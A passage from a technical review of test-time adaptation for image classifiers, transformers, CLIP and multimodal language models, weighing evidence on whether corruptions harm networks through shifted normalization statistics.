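Layer normalization calculates the statistics $m$ and $s$ for each token, both in training and in use, and stores only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2022) leaves recomputed statistics out of its comparison for this reason.

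Layer normalization undoes some shifts without any adaptation. For example, it normalizes a token with the features 0, 0, 2 and 2 to −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the output stays the same if a corruption adds 2 to all four features or doubles them. But if the corruption adds 2 to the first feature only, the output becomes roughly 0.58, −1.73, 0.58 and 0.58, so a shift in one feature also changes the normalized values of the other three. Recomputing the batch statistics would remove this kind of shift, provided that it was the same in every image.

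Researchers have two substitutes for recomputation in transformers. They can measure each feature's mean and variance over many images and move the activations back towards their source values, or they can train $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent. Training can imitate the direct correction. If a feature's values after the subtraction and division have a source mean and standard deviation of $m_s$ and $s_s$, and target values of $m_t$ and $s_t$, the settings

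$$\gamma'=\gamma\,\frac{s_s}{s_t},\qquad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\left(m_s-m_t\,\frac{s_s}{s_t}\right)$$

restore the source mean and variance of the layer's output. However, an objective that only rewards confident predictions has no particular reason to arrive at these settings.

### Convolutional networks with other normalization or more data

Schneider and colleagues compared batch normalization with group normalization and Fixup, which store no batch statistics, in ResNets of three sizes. They measured mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. It is the network's error on each ImageNet-C corruption divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, averaged over all corruptions.

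| Network | Batch normalization | Batch normalization, recomputed | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

Networks that store no normalization statistics did only 0.8 to 4.7 points better than networks with unadapted batch normalization, and 7.4 to 10.2 points worse than those with adapted batch normalization. If outdated statistics caused all the damage from corruptions, they should have done about as well as the adapted networks. The comparison is loose because the networks learned different weights, but it suggests that corruptions hurt convolutional networks with or without stored statistics.

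Pretraining changes the result more than the type of normalization does. When ResNeXt-101, a wider variant of ResNet, was trained on ImageNet alone, recomputation lowered its mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the same architecture's mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and that of a larger version rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also had mixed results with pretrained models, including worse performance for Noisy Student, a classifier trained partly on its own predictions for unlabelled photographs.

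Lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this, because a ResNeXt-101 trained on images altered with DeepAugment and AugMix started at a lower mCE of 44.5 and still improved to 38.0. The pretrained networks may instead have learned to handle the shifted statistics, perhaps because Instagram pictures already include filters, blur and heavy compression. Comparing statistic distances in both kinds of network would show whether pretraining shrank the distances, and so removed the shift, or left them large even though the gain vanished, which would make distance a poor guide to gain across networks.

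### One shift shared by all images

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the simplest statistical correction for a transformer. It averages the final representations, or embeddings, of the target images and subtracts this average from each embedding before passing it to the classifier. It changes no weights and leaves the variance unchanged.

Neural collapse is the justification for subtracting the whole target mean without knowing the source mean. In this pattern, which tends to appear late in training, the average embeddings of the classes spread out evenly around a common centre. In an idealized network with equally common classes, that centre is the origin, so the source mean is zero and the target mean equals the shift.

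Murphy and colleagues compared 50,000 clean images with copies carrying severe Gaussian noise. In ViT-Base, the average cosine similarity between an image's clean and noisy embeddings was −0.44, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. Subtracting the true average shift raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the target mean, which requires no clean images, raised it to 0.49. Correcting for each class as well raised it only to 0.64, so most of the change in direction was common to all classes. The change was also concentrated in a few features. For every corruption, the feature that changed most in an image came from a set of fewer than 50 of the 768 features in 80% of images.

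The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On severe Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 57.7%. The classifier's own arithmetic explains how this can happen. If class $c$ has weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$, subtracting a shift $\Delta$ from an embedding $h$ gives

$$w_c\cdot(h-\Delta)+b_c=w_c\cdot h+(b_c-w_c\cdot\Delta).$$

The correction only changes each class's bias. If $w_c\cdot\Delta$ is nearly the same for every class, the embedding can change direction completely without changing the ranking of the classes. A large shift in the final features may therefore do little harm, and the unadapted network already classified more than half of the noisy images correctly.

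Re-centring raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2% over all 15 corruptions, with 512 images each at the highest severity. Nearly half of that gain comes from contrast alone, which rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The other 14 corruptions gained 2.0 points on average. ImageNet-Sketch gained 1.8 points (45.4% to 47.2%) and ImageNet-R 1.1 (59.2% to 60.3%), though the uncertainty on both sets is about as large as the gains. Without contrast, re-centring therefore helps about as much on sketches as on corruptions. The large gain on contrast also appears only in ViT-Base, since the small and large versions of the same transformer gained just 3.7 and 3.2 points on it.

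Estimating the mean from images of a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points, which is further evidence that the classes share the shift. The missing classes of ImageNet-R could still do harm, because there the network must classify the same classes that determine the mean, and subtracting the mean may remove what those classes have in common.

In a ResNet-50, re-centring the final embedding raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 23.7% to 25.7%, while a version that also updated the batch normalization layers reached 31.5%. This agrees with the earlier finding that a correction at the last layer of an ordinary convolutional network can't make up for outdated statistics. A transformer has no such outdated statistics. But Murphy and colleagues studied only the final embedding, so their results don't show where in the network the shift began.

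### Normalization-layer methods on CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It classifies a picture by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the picture's. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 adaptation methods on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The test datasets include natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch) and fine-grained sets covering subjects such as pets, cars and flowers.

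| Method | What it adapts | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Fine-grained sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 25.5% | 57.2% | 63.8% |
| Tent | Normalization scales and offsets | 26.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| SAR | Normalization scales and offsets | 31.6% | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| DeYO | Normalization scales and offsets | 35.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| BATCLIP | Normalization in both encoders | 30.9% | 57.5% | 64.1% |
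| TPS | Text embeddings of the classes | 27.4% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| OnZeta | Predictions, using earlier images | 29.4% | 59.9% | 69.4% |

DeYO, which trains on confident predictions that depend on how an image's patches are arranged, gained 9.5 points on corruptions and 0.7 on natural shifts. TPS showed the opposite pattern, gaining 1.9 points on corruptions and 5.8 on natural shifts. A difference in difficulty between the test sets could explain either pattern alone, but not both.

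In line with the hypothesis, Huang and colleagues argue that corruptions disturb low-level visual statistics and so change the distribution of activations, and that adapting the normalization layers recalibrates the activations. They cite Burns and Steinhardt in support but report no measurements of the statistics. Their own results also pose a problem for this explanation, because Tent trains the same kind of parameters as DeYO and gained only 1.4 points on corruptions. If access to the normalization layers were the main factor, Tent should have done much better. The choice of training images and objective evidently matters at least as much.

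The average for natural shifts also hides differences that are relevant to claim 3. BATCLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 74.0% to 76.0% but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch from 46.1% to 44.3%, even though both are usually classified as artistic shifts.

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured CLIP's features and found that image embeddings crowd together as a corruption gets more severe, whether or not the images belong to the same class. On CIFAR-100-C, the variance between class averages had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy over 76 conditions. Calculating this variance requires the true labels, so a deployed system could not use it.

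Their explanation rests on the fact that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. In a simplified two-class model with many images, the variance between classes is

$$V=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d+s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+s^2n},$$

where $\mu$ is the part of the representation that identifies the class, $d$ counts features unrelated to the class, $\delta$ is a shift common to all images, $n$ counts features that carry random noise, and $s$ is the severity. With $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=1$, $d=3$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2=4$ and $n=0$, the variance falls from 0.25 on clean images to 0.125 at $s=1$. The common shift takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for the class.

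Bao and colleagues train the layer-normalization parameters to spread the predicted classes apart. In their model, a single training step reduces the scale of the features that carry the common shift, whereas recomputing statistics would return those features to their source means. Both can help with the same corruption, so a gain from training normalization parameters doesn't show which of the two happened.

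### Shared after pooling, specific to each token before it

In a multimodal language model, a vision encoder turns an image into tokens, a projector converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model reads them together with the text of the question. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* describes the most direct attempt to correct feature statistics in such models. The experiments used three models (InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B), 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes from the RealWorldQA benchmark, and 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

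Their correction moves each feature to its source mean and standard deviation:

$$T(x)=\mu_s+\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}(x-\mu_t).$$

This method is the transformer counterpart of recomputing statistics. It was applied at several depths of the vision encoder, with separate statistics for each token position.

| Model | Accuracy lost to corruption (points) | Gain, every layer corrected fully | Gain, layers weighted by statistic distance |
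|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.3 | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 10.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Even the weighted version recovered only 9–15% of the loss. Most of the gain came from corruptions that act smoothly over the whole image. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 5.7 points for contrast, 3.2 for defocus blur, 2.6 for fog and 1.8 for zoom blur. It rose by 0.1 for pixelation and fell by 1.1 for JPEG compression.

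The researchers also tried a more flexible correction, a small neural network trained on pairs of clean and corrupted tokens from 500 images. Even with these pairs, which no test-time method could obtain, the network recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy on the remaining images, and only at a shallow layer. Moving each token part of the way towards its own clean value, however, restored accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A correction at a single layer could therefore work, but it would have to be different for every token.

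To find out why, the researchers split the shift into parts. Let $\delta_{it}$ be the change that a corruption makes to token $t$ of image $i$, with $N$ images of $T$ tokens each. Let $\mu$ be its average over everything, $\mu_t$ its average at position $t$, and $m_i$ its average within image $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i,t}\lVert\delta_{it}\rVert^2=NT\lVert\mu\rVert^2+N\sum_t\lVert\mu_t-\mu\rVert^2+T\sum_i\lVert m_i-\mu\rVert^2+\sum_{i,t}\lVert\delta_{it}-\mu_t-m_i+\mu\rVert^2 .$$

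The terms on the right-hand side measure, from left to right, the part common to all tokens, the part that depends on position, the part that depends on the image, and the remainder. A correction that ignores the individual image can remove only the common and positional parts. The remainder was by far the largest part at every layer. The common part was modest in the first blocks and vanished deeper in the encoder.

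Image classifiers usually pool their tokens, for example by averaging them into one vector, so a correction can repair the pooled vector without repairing the individual tokens. Suppose the four tokens of one image shift by +11, −9, +6 and −4, and those of another by −7, +9, −3 and +5. The average shift is +1 in both images, so subtracting 1 from every token repairs both averages, but the tokens of the first image are still off by +10, −10, +5 and −5.

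If the common part has squared length $g^2$ and the token-specific parts are independent with squared length $r^2$, averaging over $T$ tokens raises the common share from $g^2/(g^2+r^2)$ to $g^2/(g^2+r^2/T)$. For $g^2=1$, $r^2=99$ and 400 tokens, it rises from 1% to about 80%. In the measurements too, the common shift made up most of the total after averaging at almost every layer tested.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on averaged tokens to recognize five types of scene. Corruption lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%. Matching means and variances raised it to 84.0%, and accuracy improved for all 45 combinations of model and corruption. The same form of correction, applied to every token at the same place in the network, recovered none of the accuracy lost on the questions.

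The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of pooling, because the tasks also differ. A night drive and a residential street differ across the whole image, while the answer to a question may depend on one small sign. The scene types also came from clustering the clean features, which favours a method that restores those features. Still, the result gives a plausible reason why statistics that work for classification fail elsewhere. Matching them can repair an image's average features, which are enough for many classifiers, while leaving its details wrong.

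### Gains on renditions and sketches

Gradient-based adaptation of transformers provides the clearest evidence against a sharp distinction between corruptions and other shifts. *DOME* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) reports the following accuracies for ViT-Base, with ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 59.2% | 44.9% |
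| ActMAD | 66.3% | 60.2% | 46.2% |
| Tent | 59.6% | 63.9% | 49.1% |
| DeYO | 66.4% | 68.7% | 50.3% |
| DOME | 66.7% | 68.7% | 53.9% |

DeYO gained 10.9 points on corruptions, 9.5 on renditions and 5.4 on sketches. DOME gained 11.2, 9.5 and 9.0 points on the same three shifts. Recomputing a ResNet-50's statistics gained only 2 to 4 points on renditions and sketches, so these transformers recovered far more of the accuracy lost to shifts that the hypothesis treats as high-level. Tent gained slightly more on renditions than on corruptions, but only because it collapsed on fog, where accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. It gained 8.9 points on the other 14 corruptions.

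DOME's figures call for caution because Xu and colleagues trained its encoder, before any testing, on 15 synthetic corruptions and five of ImageNet-R's styles, including sketches. The encoder describes each picture's style, and DOME uses the description to adjust the classifier's normalized features. Without the encoder, the same entropy-based training reached 62.9% on ImageNet-R and 49.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. DeYO had no such preparation, so it is the fairer example.

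DeYO also produced a far larger gain on renditions here than it did on CLIP's natural shifts. This may be partly because the CLIP average also includes new and specially selected photographs. CLIP also started at 74.0% on ImageNet-R, above the 68.7% that ViT-Base reached after adaptation, so it may have already learned in pretraining what it would otherwise have learned from adaptation.

ActMAD's results differ from those of the other methods and support the hypothesis most. ActMAD trains the network to match stored means and variances of the source activations at many layers. It did as well as DeYO on corruptions, with a gain of 10.8 points, but gained only 1.0 on renditions and 1.3 on sketches. Matching statistics therefore helped mainly with corruptions, while training for confident predictions helped with all three.

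Kojima and colleagues matched only the final features, with less clear results. One version of their method trained ViT-Base's layer-normalization parameters to align the overall distribution of those features. This reduced error from 61.9% to 46.7% on ImageNet-C and from 64.1% to 57.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Matching only the means worked equally well on ImageNet-C. The gain on sketches was 45% of the gain on corruptions, compared with 12% for ActMAD. Sketches might benefit more from correcting late features, consistent with claim 3, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. SHOT-IM, which uses no source statistics, reduced error on sketches further, to 56.1%.

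The full version of their method also aligns the average features of each predicted class. Kojima and colleagues ran it on 12 networks, which allows a direct comparison between architectures. The table shows six, including DeiT and BeiT, which are transformers with different training, and MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention.

| Network | Normalization | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch gain relative to corruption gain |
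|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 23.2 | 5.4 | 23% |
| ResNet-101 | Batch | 22.1 | 5.5 | 25% |
| ViT-Base | Layer | 18.0 | 8.1 | 45% |
| DeiT-Base | Layer | 13.0 | 6.6 | 51% |
| MLP-Mixer-Base | Layer | 20.9 | 10.1 | 48% |
| BeiT-Large | Layer | 9.9 | 4.3 | 43% |

Every network gained more from adaptation on corruptions than on sketches. The sketch gain was 40–51% of the corruption gain in all ten networks with layer normalization, and 23–25% in the two ResNets. Starting accuracy doesn't explain this difference between networks. MLP-Mixer-Base and ResNet-101 had similar errors on both test sets before adaptation and gained about the same on corruptions, yet the Mixer gained nearly twice as much on sketches. About half of the contrast between corruptions and sketches therefore seems to depend on the kind of network.

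### Why these gains don't implicate the statistics

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *MoETTA* that Tent, EATA, SAR and DeYO adapt only the scales and offsets of normalization layers. This doesn't mean that every problem these methods fix is a problem with feature statistics, as a small example shows.

Suppose a classifier adds an outline feature to a texture feature and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. In photographs, dogs have an outline of +1 and a texture of +2, and cats have −1 and −2. In sketches, the outlines stay the same, but the texture is +2 or −2 at random because it depends on the pencil strokes. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the texture feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 in both collections. Every statistic distance is therefore zero, and recomputing the statistics changes nothing. The classifier still gets half of the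 sketches wrong, since a dog scores either 3 or −1. Scaling the texture feature to a quarter of its size corrects every error, because dogs then score 1.5 or 0.5 and cats score −1.5 or −0.5.

Training $\gamma$ can therefore repair damage that doesn't show up in means and variances. It is less certain that confidence-based training would make this repair, since the classifier was most confident when texture and outline agreed, and giving texture more weight would also raise its confidence on many images. That may be one reason why DeYO's choice of which images to learn from matters so much.

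Results from gradient methods on mixed data are also evidence against an explanation based on pooled statistics. Recomputing the statistics in a ResNet-50 lost almost all of its gain when the corruptions were shuffled, whereas a recent gradient-based method cited by Fan and colleagues fell only from 71.3% accuracy on separate shifts to 65.9% on mixed ones. Fan and colleagues also compared the changes that Tent made to the same network's parameters on each of 15 corruptions, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Noise and blur tend to change a feature's spread in opposite directions, so changes that only corrected the statistics would probably be less similar across corruptions. This evidence is only suggestive, because in their mathematical model even unrelated solutions reached from the same starting point have a similarity of about 0.5.

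A cleaner experiment would adapt a transformer in two steps. The first would set the scale and offset of each layer in order, using the formulas for $\gamma'$ and $\beta'$ given earlier, and record the gain on renditions. The second would train the same parameters with DeYO while holding each feature's mean and variance at their source values. Any further gain would have to come from something other than those statistics.

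### Which of the four claims carry over

Claim 1 carries over best. The multimodal experiment weighted layers based on the KL divergence between source and target statistics, and the weights were highest in the earliest layers. An extra factor reduced the weights of deeper layers until enough images had passed through them, which may exaggerate the pattern a little. In the clustering results described under *ZOTTA*, shifted and source images were also easiest to tell apart in a transformer's early layers. Neither result rules out large shifts in later layers, and the final embeddings in ViT-Base did move.

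Claim 2 holds only in part. Matching means and variances can restore a good deal of accuracy when a classifier uses pooled features, as ActMAD did on ImageNet-C. Matching restored very little when a language model took every token as input, and recomputing the statistics did not help the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion images. Shifted statistics are therefore more than a by-product of batch normalization, but the benefit of correcting them depends on how the network was trained and what kind of model uses its features.

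For claim 3, results from transformers show the same difference in gains but do not support the proposed cause. Gains were larger on corruptions in both ActMAD's results and the CLIP comparison, but re-centring helped on sketches nearly as much as on most corruptions. No study covered here compares a transformer's early and late statistic distances on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so where the rendition shift occurs is as uncertain as it is in convolutional networks.

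Of the claims, Claim 4 fits this evidence worst. In the multimodal models, noise and contrast had the largest common shift at a shallow layer, up to 30% of the total. The weighted correction gained 5.7 points on contrast but only about 0.6 on Gaussian noise, less than it gained on defocus blur, which had no sizable common shift. Similarly, noise typically rotated the final embeddings of ViT-Base by more than 90 degrees, but correcting the rotation gained less than a point.
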